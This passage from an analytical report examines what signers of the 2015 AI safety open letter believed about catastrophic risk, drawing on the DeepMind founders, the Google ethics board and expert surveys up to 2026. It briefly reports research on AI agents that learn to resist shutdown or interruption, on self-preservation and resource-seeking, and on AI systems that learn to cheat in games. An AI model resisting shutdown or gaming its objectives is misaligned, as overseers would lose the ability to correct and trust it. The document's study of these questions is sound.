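Russell suspected that his colleagues were more worried than they said publicly. He wrote that "senior people in the field who have never publicly evinced any concern before" were privately thinking that they needed to take the issue very seriously, and the sooner the better. If many researchers were hiding their worry, the sceptical interviews would make the field seem less concerned than it was.

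Researchers had a reason to avoid speaking publicly about catastrophic risk. Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics avoided it for fear of being confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". The magazine's reporter thought the quarrel over Bostrom's book had made it hard for anyone to take a middle position in public. Davison began his remarks on the singularity by admitting that he was "going out on a limb" among serious scientists, and he was already a professor, with less to lose than a doctoral student looking for a first job.

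It is hard to tell how much hidden worry there was. Russell gave no names or numbers, and colleagues who shared his concern were the most likely to confide in him, while others may have agreed out of politeness. Taking "this issue very seriously" could also mean only that they accepted the research claim. Russell knew the field as well as anyone, so his report probably shows that some senior researchers kept quiet about their concern, but it can't show that they were typical.

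Other researchers had reasons to sign even if they did not worry about catastrophe. Selman wanted the letter to calm the press, and Krakovna told Popular Science that the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". On her account, signing was partly a way to tell the public that the field could be trusted, and a researcher could do that sincerely while believing there was nothing to fear.

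Funding may also have been a motive for signing. AI had been through several "winters", periods in which disappointed funders withdrew. In 2013 LeCun wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades" and had to stop. Talk of demons and extinction was another kind of hype, and it could lead to restrictions as well as disappointment. A letter that praised the field's progress and promised attention to safety was a sensible defence against both. Some researchers also stood to gain directly from safety research, although Musk announced his $10 million only after the first signatures were in. None of the signers quoted here gave funding as a reason for signing, so this motive is inferred from their interests. Selman and Krakovna, by contrast, openly described the wish to reassure people.

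Fear for one's reputation and the wish to calm the public both make it harder to infer belief from a signature. A researcher who was secretly anxious could sign as a respectable way to show concern, since the president of the AAAI was near the top of the list, while an unworried one could sign to look responsible. Both motives will also make people sound less worried in public than they might in private.

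Still, most of the scepticism was probably genuine. Selman, Dietterich and Horvitz made a specific technical argument about the amount of computation required, which they would not have needed just to reassure newspaper readers. Horvitz had also expressed similar doubt and caution years before the letter drew press attention. Prospect's *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* describes most "real AI researchers" as caring about short-term problems and disliking speculation about the long term. This is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the interviews better than the idea that many researchers were secretly afraid. An anonymous questionnaire would be a better test, because respondents would have no reputation to protect.

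### The statements compared

The table shows where eleven of the signers stood on each claim. It omits DeepMind's founders, and also Krakovna, who described the organisers' aims and other people's opinions but did not estimate the danger herself. Only four of the eleven gave the risk claim any real support. LeCun, Dietterich and Horvitz are the hardest to place because they gave no figures, and "very unlikely" and "very small" could mean one in fifty or one in a million.

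| Signer | Date of statements | Research claim | Risk claim | Priority claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selman | 2015 | Yes, for "a few people" | Not supported | No |
| Etzioni | 2015–17 | Yes | Doubted for coming decades, then open | No |
| Walsh | 2017 | Yes | Not too worried, given current research | No |
| LeCun | 2015 | Yes | "Very unlikely" | No |
| Bengio | 2016 | Yes | Not addressed for the long term | No |
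| Dietterich | 2015 | Yes | "Very small", but possible | No |
| Horvitz | 2011, 2015 | Yes | "Very small", but possible | No |
| Hinton | 2015 | Unclear, since he thought control hopeless | Leaned towards it, after 2070 | Not stated |
| Russell | 2014–15 | Yes | Yes | Close to it |
| Shanahan | 2015 | Not stated | Yes, if the blurb is accurate | Not stated |
| Davison | By 2015 | Yes, at least for public discussion | Leaned towards it | Not stated |

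## What DeepMind's founders believed when they signed

All three of DeepMind's founders had signed the letter by the day of its release, and Scott Alexander mentioned their signatures together in his entry for Shane Legg. The founders had come to AI by different routes, though readers could easily have taken their signatures for the opinion of one company. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes how Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, started the company in London in November 2010 with Legg, whom he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days. Their aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person.

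People who stake their careers on building such a program presumably think they might succeed, so the founders had already accepted the research document's assumption that the chance of success was not negligible. Whether they were worried depends on how likely they thought success was to end in catastrophe.

### Shane Legg

Legg had written about the danger seven years before the letter, in the doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines he completed in 2008. In its last chapter he argued that scientists should take such machines seriously, although the subject was "almost taboo" among researchers. He began from the view that the brain is a physical machine with obvious room for improvement. It runs on about 25 watts, and its nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second. Wires on the microchips of the time carried signals about four million times faster, and engineers could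 build a computer far larger than a skull.

Legg then discussed three ways to build an intelligent machine: scaling down a mathematical model of an ideal agent, simulating the brain, and evolving intelligence in software. He couldn't say how likely any of them was to work, but he thought it was not obvious that all of them would fail. If one did work, he expected people to build a much more powerful machine soon afterwards, leading to Good's intelligence explosion. He concluded that even a small chance of success in the foreseeable future was a reason to prepare, because waiting until success looked likely would leave too little time. Russell and his co-drafters later made almost the same argument in the research document.

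Legg wrote in his thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that it could bring great prosperity or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", but he didn't estimate the odds of disaster. In 2011 he gave estimates to an interviewer who was emailing experts about the risks of AI. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said he didn't know the chance of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

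The question was about badly made AI, so these percentages may not be his overall estimate of the danger. Let *q* be the chance that human-level AI, once it arrives, is badly made. On Legg's lower figure, the chance of extinction from AI built by 2050 is

0.9 × *q* × 0.05 = 0.045 × *q*.

This is below one in a thousand only if *q* is below about 2%, which would mean trusting developers to get it right 98 times out of 100. Legg thought people's awareness of the risks was "too low", so he probably didn't trust developers that much. He therefore almost certainly believed the risk claim.

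He also held the priority claim. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought that reducing the risks of AI would take much more money than people were spending.

Legg doubted how much anyone could do so early. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how human-level AI would work, and that without such an understanding an abstract analysis of safety would be "very shaky". He was also unsure about the intelligence explosion, which he thought might be very fast, or might be impossible because even the best algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power. Unlike Legg, Selman later treated a similar limit as a reason not to worry much.

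By signing, Legg therefore endorsed the claim he had qualified most. The letter calls for research and says there are concrete directions to pursue "today", but in 2011 Legg had been more certain of the danger than of the research. He may have become more hopeful by 2015. In another interview, quoted by Slate Star Codex, he said he expected the world to pass human-level AI in the mid-2020s and the risks to become "practically important" only after that.

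### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis's beliefs are harder to determine. He first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in machines that might surpass humans. Hodson reports that he mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event, so his presence may not show that he shared the hopes or fears of the people it was meant for. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

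In 2014 Hassabis told MIT Technology Review that the possible downsides of advanced AI were something people at Google "need to be cognizant of". He then laughed and added, "We're still playing Atari games currently," referring to DeepMind's best-known result, a program that taught itself to play old video games. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reproduces the passage, in which the magazine's writer took the plan for an ethics board as a sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress. Hassabis said only that DeepMind was on "the first rungs". He thought the danger was worth planning for but too distant to be frightening, and he did not estimate how likely it was.

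The three founders took a similar tone in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), a statement for the website Edge. They wrote that they had spent years "standing up for" safety and ethics as a topic everyone should think about very seriously. They denied that human-level AI was just around the corner, and called the reality "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. They thought the remaining technical problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve, which would give the field time to deal with the safety questions.

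Here the founders make the research claim clearly but don't say how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The joint wording may also hide a disagreement about timing. If a generation is about 25 years, they meant around 2040, but Legg had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He may have changed his mind, accepted vaguer wording to suit his colleagues, or understood "a generation" as a group of people rather than a length of time. The statement also gives no sign that one of the three founders had ranked AI first among the century's dangers.

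Hassabis signed the letter and also commented on the research document. The footnote thanking him in the January version doesn't name Legg or Suleyman, though it ends with "many others". Because he commented, Hassabis had probably read the pages on machines that resist being switched off, which many signers may not have done. But his comments could have been about any part of the document, and he could have thought those pages were worth including without believing the danger was large.

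Elon Musk, who had been an outside investor in DeepMind, wrote in a 2014 comment preserved in *Timeline of DeepMind* that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could "shape and control" digital superintelligences. He mentioned DeepMind just before this but named none of its founders. If this description fits Hassabis, then Hassabis thought superhuman AI would be dangerous without precautions and expected the precautions to work. He could still have either accepted or rejected the risk claim, depending on how confident he was in the precautions.

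### Mustafa Suleyman

On 5 June 2015, five months after the letter came out, Suleyman spoke about existential risk at a machine learning conference in London. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, Wall Street Journal, 2015) quotes him as calling it "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He complained that it had completely overshadowed the debate. He described AI as a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct", and compared it to washing machines and tractors. Business Insider's *Google* (2015) reports that he also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he presented as more urgent.

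Mizroch went further in the opening sentence and reported that Google's researchers considered anyone who talked of AI destroying humanity "preposterous". In the full quotation, which Consumerist's *Google* (2015) also prints, Suleyman applied that word to spending time on "consciousness and robot rights". Mizroch made a signer sound more scornful than his own words did, after reporters in January had made the signers sound more frightened than the letter's text did.

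Suleyman plainly rejected the priority claim. It is less clear that he rejected the risk claim, because a risk can distract people from nearer problems and still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. His comparison with washing machines suggests that he thought control would be easy. But the research document treats control of very capable systems as an unsolved problem, and a washing machine can't work out that being unplugged would stop it from finishing its task. He was also speaking for a company whose products the public might come to fear, which gave him a reason to sound calm.

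In his later remarks, he described the danger as distant but did not deny it. According to Nature World News (2016), he described Google's ethics board as focused on fully general learning systems, and said the company was decades away from the risks the board was originally meant for. In October 2016, he told Fortune (2016) that AI was still decades away from replacing human workers on a large scale. Confino (2023) reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* that he was still calling existential risk a distraction in 2023.

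Suleyman sounded the least concerned of the founders in public, but he seems to have worked hardest for the board. A 2026 *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, describes him as the most eager of the company's leaders to press Google for one. Perhaps he wanted the board mainly as a safeguard against nearer problems, such as misuse by governments, or perhaps he worried more about powerful AI than he let on at conferences.

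### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reports of the price ranged from about $400 million to more than $600 million. Mizroch reported that DeepMind had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, and that Google also had to keep DeepMind's AI work out of military and intelligence use. Neither company announced the board at the time. Hurn (2017) wrote in the Guardian that the public learned of it through a leak to the news site The Information, and that senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it.

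Hodson gave the fullest account in 2019. A person familiar with the deal told him that in the year before the sale the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It put the board in control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if anyone ever created it. A second source said all three founders were on the board. The agreement's terms are less certain than its existence, because both sources were anonymous and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it.

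There is almost no public record of what the board did. In June 2015 Suleyman promised, "We will make it public in due course." Hassabis told a reporter in January 2016 that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". A year later DeepMind still wouldn't name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had met. DeepMind was more open about a separate board for its health projects. According to an article that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, that board had public members, first met in June 2016 and planned to issue annual statements.

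The founders' demand for the main board is evidence of what they believed in 2013, even if the board did nothing. Insisting on it could have lowered the price of a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars or driven the buyer away, and people rarely take that risk for something they consider unimportant. Signing an open letter is weaker evidence, because it took a few minutes and earned mostly praise.

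A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that 90% of founders who were worried about catastrophe would sign the letter, along with 60% of unworried ones. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so someone who was 50% confident that a founder was worried should become 60% confident on seeing the signature. Now suppose that 30% of worried founders would hold out for a board with legal powers, but only 3% of unworried ones would. The ratio is 10, which should raise the same 50% confidence to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but an act is stronger evidence of worry when unworried people are much less likely than worried people to do it.

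The real ratio for the board was probably lower than 10, because the founders had another reason to want it. According to Hodson, Hassabis had always tried to protect DeepMind's independence, and the arrangement kept Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. A board that included the founders would give them a say over the most valuable thing they might ever make, which an ambitious founder with no fear of AI could have wanted. No one outside the deal knows what the founders gave up to get the condition, and Google may have agreed to it easily if its negotiators thought AGI was remote. The agreement is strong evidence that the founders expected AGI to matter enormously, and weaker evidence that they expected it to be dangerous. Because the three sold the company together, it is also poor evidence of how worried each of them was.

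### Early safety research at DeepMind

Besides the founders, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted half a dozen other Google staff among the first signers, including Laurent Orseau, who worked at DeepMind. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a paper on how to let people interrupt a learning agent without the agent learning to prevent the interruptions. An agent that earns less reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped, which is a simple form of the control problem that the research document raises.

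In a June article that it placed in Fortune (2016), Google called doomsday scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration" and gave research on interrupting AI systems as an example of its safety work. The following year, DeepMind's researchers used simple games to test whether AI systems would learn to cheat, Meyer (2017) reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*.

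This research required salaries and time, so it shows more commitment than a signature does, but only to the research claim. A company might study interruption because it fears losing control of a superhuman machine, or because it wants a warehouse robot that people can stop safely. Orseau's choice of subject is also stronger evidence about Orseau than about the founders, who employed around 140 researchers by mid-2015.

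### What each founder's signature added

Legg's signature added almost nothing to what was known about his beliefs, though the letter made his concern visible to people who had never heard of him. He had already said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the century's greatest risk, and he would probably have signed a call for safety research even if he had become less worried since then.

Hassabis's views were less well documented, so his signature added more to what was known. It showed that the head of a leading AI company would publicly support research on keeping AI safe, and the footnote suggests that he knew this research included controlling superhuman machines. But the demand for an ethics board, made before the letter, had already shown that he took the subject seriously. Neither act shows how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

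Suleyman's signature was a poor guide to his beliefs. Anyone who took it as support for the priority claim would have been wrong within five months, and his public remarks don't show whether he believed the risk claim. Someone counting worried experts in January 2015 could have included Legg without seeing the letter, but would have needed more evidence than the letter to include either of the other two founders.

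## What surveys of AI researchers showed about the same beliefs

The letter recorded only a signature from each person, whereas survey respondents can say separately, and anonymously, whether they think safety research is worth doing and whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Four surveys took place close enough to January 2015 to be useful here. Their published results don't separate signers from non-signers, so they describe the field that the expert signers came from rather than the signers themselves.

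### The Georgia poll and the weight of a signature

The University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran a small poll partly in response to the letter, which the institute's newsletter called "rather modest". Of the respondents, 66% supported research into AI's negative effects, while 32% expected a significant threat to human existence. Support for such research is therefore limited evidence that someone fears catastrophe.

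Take 100 respondents who answered in these proportions. As only 32 expected the threat, at least 34 of the 66 backers did not.

| | Backed research | Did not back it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the threat | at most 32 | at least 0 | 32 |
| Did not expect it | at least 34 | at most 34 | 68 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio compares how often the two kinds of people backed research. The share was at most 100% among those who expected the threat, and at least 34/68, or half, among those who did not. Therefore

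likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / 0.5 = 2.

In the poll, 32% of respondents expected the threat and 66% backed research. Even if everyone who expected the threat also backed research, they would make up only 32/66, or 48%, of its supporters. If people who expected the threat were no more likely than others to back research, they would make up 32% of its supporters, and knowing that a respondent backed research would not help predict whether they expected the threat.

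At most 2 of the 11 current and former faculty members (18%) expected the threat, compared with at most 2 of the 7 who backed research (29%). Six of the 11 (55%) thought nobody would ever build a superintelligence, compared with 27% of all respondents.

One respondent commented that "excessive reliance on machines we do not fully understand is always hazardous," which suggests why someone might back research without fearing extinction. The newsletter's writers thought such reliance was perhaps the real issue, and that the concern applied even if nobody ever built a truly intelligent machine.

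The poll was unscientific and drew only about 70 replies, so its margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points even if the respondents had been a random sample, which they were not. If only 55% of the wider group backed research, the limit on the ratio would rise from 2 to about 3. The poll's questions also differed from the letter's text. Respondents meant less by "threat" than the word suggests. Since 93% of them expected AI to benefit society overall, at least 25 of the 32 who saw a threat to human existence must have expected that benefit too.

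The limit also applies to agreeing that research is worthwhile. Signing a letter takes more effort than agreeing with it, and if worried people were more likely to make that effort, a signature would be stronger evidence of worry than a "yes" in an email poll.

### The most-cited researchers in 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average answers for the two worst outcomes.

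| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added all respondents' average estimates for "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes and wrote that "the experts" put the chance of one or the other at 31%. But about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Those people were more interested in general machine intelligence than most of the field, and much more pessimistic. The most-cited researchers, who are more like the letter's eminent signatories, put the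 chance of existential catastrophe at 8% on average.

Müller and Bostrom had asked for the chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive, a figure that the letter's research document left out. Someone who gave the average answer of 8%, and thought such machines had only an even chance of ever arriving, would put the overall risk at 4%, which most people would call non-negligible.

But an average doesn't show how many people were worried. If 26 of the 29 most-cited researchers had answered 2% and the other three 60%, the average would also be 8%. Most of the 71 who did not reply may also have had different views from those who did. The invitation gave the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which could have attracted people who took the subject seriously and put off those who didn't. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who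 had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time.

Müller and Bostrom knew of this problem. They urged people to reply even if they considered the exercise futile, and later sent personal emails pressing 28 non-respondents to take part, but only three did. The published check compares when those three expected intelligent machines, not how dangerous they expected them to be, so it doesn't help with the risk claim.

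The paper also cites a 1972 poll in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". AI researchers evidently disagreed about this risk more than forty years before the 2015 letter.

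### Etzioni's poll and the reply from Dafoe and Russell

Etzioni, who had signed the letter, thought Bostrom's survey gave a misleading picture of expert opinion, and in March 2016 he ran his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the details. The AAAI sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

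- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

That September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the respondents saw no threat worth discussing.

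Stuart Russell, one of those respondents, had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected that Etzioni had asked respondents only about dates and inferred their views on the threat to humanity. Bostrom thought researchers gave too little weight to late arrival in their forecasts, so he too might well have answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell added that nobody dismisses the catastrophic risks of climate change because they are decades away, and that the same results could have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

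They were right that a forecast of when a machine will arrive does not reveal whether the forecaster thinks it will be safe, but they overstated their evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had asked the people who should know, and that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those researchers replied, and "on balance bad" could mean lasting unemployment or tyranny as well as extinction. AI Impacts cites their article under a bolder headline, "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", which 29 replies are too few to support. The present headline uses "We" instead, which limits the claim to the two men's own views.

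Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data. He did not explain how his data related to risk.

Etzioni's poll is still useful evidence about one step in the argument. The letter's research document had said that few people would argue with great confidence that the chance of superhuman AI was negligible, but a quarter of the fellows who replied chose "never". Etzioni offered only four answers, so they may not all have been very confident, but scepticism about superintelligence was clearly common among senior researchers. The editor of *AI Magazine* had reported that many AAAI fellows signed the letter, so Etzioni could also have learned how dangerous a group that included many signers thought AI was if he had added a question about it.

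### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Dafoe had already helped to collect better data when he wrote the reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016. The organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015, the year of the letter, at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The organisers offered payment, kept the answers confidential and did not mention the survey's content in the invitation, so people had less chance to opt in or out because of their views on risk.

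Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed such machines would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The median answers were 5% for an "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, 10% for a bad one, and 20% for an extremely good one.

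So at least half of the respondents gave catastrophe a 5% chance or more if such machines arrived. The leading signers expressed much less worry in interviews, where phrases such as "very unlikely" were common. Anonymity may explain part of the difference. The format may too, since a person who has to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in each without thinking hard. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives the full questions, acknowledges that the 5% could be a "misuse of small probabilities".

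The respondents' answers about dates are also a reason not to trust exact figures. Respondents who were asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a combined forecast of an even chance within 45 years. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast was an even chance within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues asked separately about AI safety research. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority than it had, 12% wanted a lower one, and most of the rest were content with the current level. Like the letter, their definition of safety research was broad. It covered long-term existential risk, but also formal verification, making algorithms easier to interpret, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so someone could want more of it for very ordinary reasons.

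The organisers then showed some respondents Russell's own version of the research document's argument about mismatched goals, self-preservation and resources. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted. The answers therefore show what researchers thought of the document's most alarming pages. In 2017 Slate Star Codex set out the results:

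| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other AI problems? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

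Seventy percent thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems in AI. AI Impacts described this as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments, and pointed out that a third of respondents considered the work at least as valuable as other work. That is accurate, but most respondents considered it less valuable. Only about 8% rated it more valuable than other work in the field, which is close to the claim that it should be a priority.

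Scott Alexander, who disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, found these answers hard to reconcile. He estimated that half the experts saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, 40% thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's concern. He multiplied these shares to estimate that about 14% believed all three, but only 5% ranked the problem among the field's most important. He suggested that some researchers accepted the arguments without letting themselves worry.

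Alexander's multiplication assumes that each person's answers are unrelated to one another, which he acknowledged he couldn't check without individual data. The answers are also less contradictory than he thought. A researcher can consider a problem real and still believe that nobody can usefully work on it until the machines are better understood, as Legg half believed in 2011.

The 2016 survey also allows a better version of the Georgia calculation. Count as worried anyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and suppose for simplicity that this was exactly half the respondents. Count as supporters of research the 88% who did not want less of it. Then at least 38 of every 50 unworried researchers, or 76%, supported research, and

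likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.3.

On these figures, learning that a researcher thought safety research worth doing could raise the probability that the researcher was worried from 50% to 57% at most. But the letter asked for "expanded" research. If only the 48% who wanted more research count as agreeing with the letter, the probability could be as high as 100%, because all of them could have belonged to the worried half. How much a signature showed therefore depends partly on how seriously the signer took the word "expanded".

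The survey's main weakness is non-response. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on people who had not replied and found only small differences from respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but the two groups could still have differed in opinion. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, about a tenth of those contacted would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. So the claim that real AI researchers were not worried was false, although we can't tell from the survey whether the true share of worried researchers was nearer 10% or 50%.

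### Surveys from 2019 to 2026

Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, helped survey machine-learning researchers again in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same as in 2016. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in 2016.

Grace repeated the original survey from June to August 2022 and in October 2023, with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the three rounds.

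| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want safety research to have higher priority | 48% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with three wordings given to different respondents, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked thought that other people's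 fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

About 15% of the people contacted took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich declined after reading the questions, complaining that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He had signed the 2015 letter but would not answer an anonymous questionnaire about extinction, which illustrates how separate the two subjects were for some signers.

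If many others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates the field's worry. Grace answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines and were unlikely to have taken part out of fear. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is strong evidence that people already worried about AI were not solely responsible for the result, but people who have hardly thought about a question may just pick a small round number.

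In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London objected that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were each more common than either. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

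O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 replies, more than Grace had. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The replies they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. They also surveyed a wider group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the results, answers "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because the survey asked an open question about respondents' single greatest worry. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity, but was more worried about fake videos in this year's election, would have answered "misinformation". The question is a good test of which concern researchers put first, but a bad test of whether they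 think AI poses an existential risk. Grace's 5% is the probability that the median respondent assigned, while O'Donovan's 3% is a share of respondents, so the two figures don't conflict.

A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues summarise, comes closest to this report's definition of catastrophic risk. Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Thirty-six percent agreed. The figure is uncertain because only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. However, "plausible" means nearly the same as "non-negligible", and respondents did not have to estimate a probability.

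For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 20% thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated, and they could have signed the 2015 letter without contradicting either view.

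Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the usual name for the argument about self-preservation and resources that the letter's research document had described ten years earlier. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the ideas better. He may be right, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to read about it. His sample was small and included fellows of an AI safety programme, who made up most of the 9% of respondents working on safety. Including them probably raised the 77% slightly, but academics and people in industry also agreed with the statement on average.

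Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on the newest survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and someone may want a slowdown to protect jobs or limit the power of a few companies. Still, majority support for a slowdown contrasts sharply with the 2015 letter, which celebrated the field's steady progress.

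### Why later answers do not describe 2015

The later surveys don't show what the signers must have meant, even though the median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 and might also have been 5% in January 2015. People like round numbers, and a median can stay at 5% while opinions change around it. Between 2022 and 2023, the average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance they gave to an extremely good one halved. Zhang's figure for 2019 was also 2%, not 5%.

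The respondents were also different people. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two conferences in 2016 and to about 20,000 from six publication venues in 2023. The median respondent in 2016 had worked in the field for six years. If that was still true in 2023, half of the later respondents began their careers after the letter came out, and their beliefs can't be evidence of what its signers believed.

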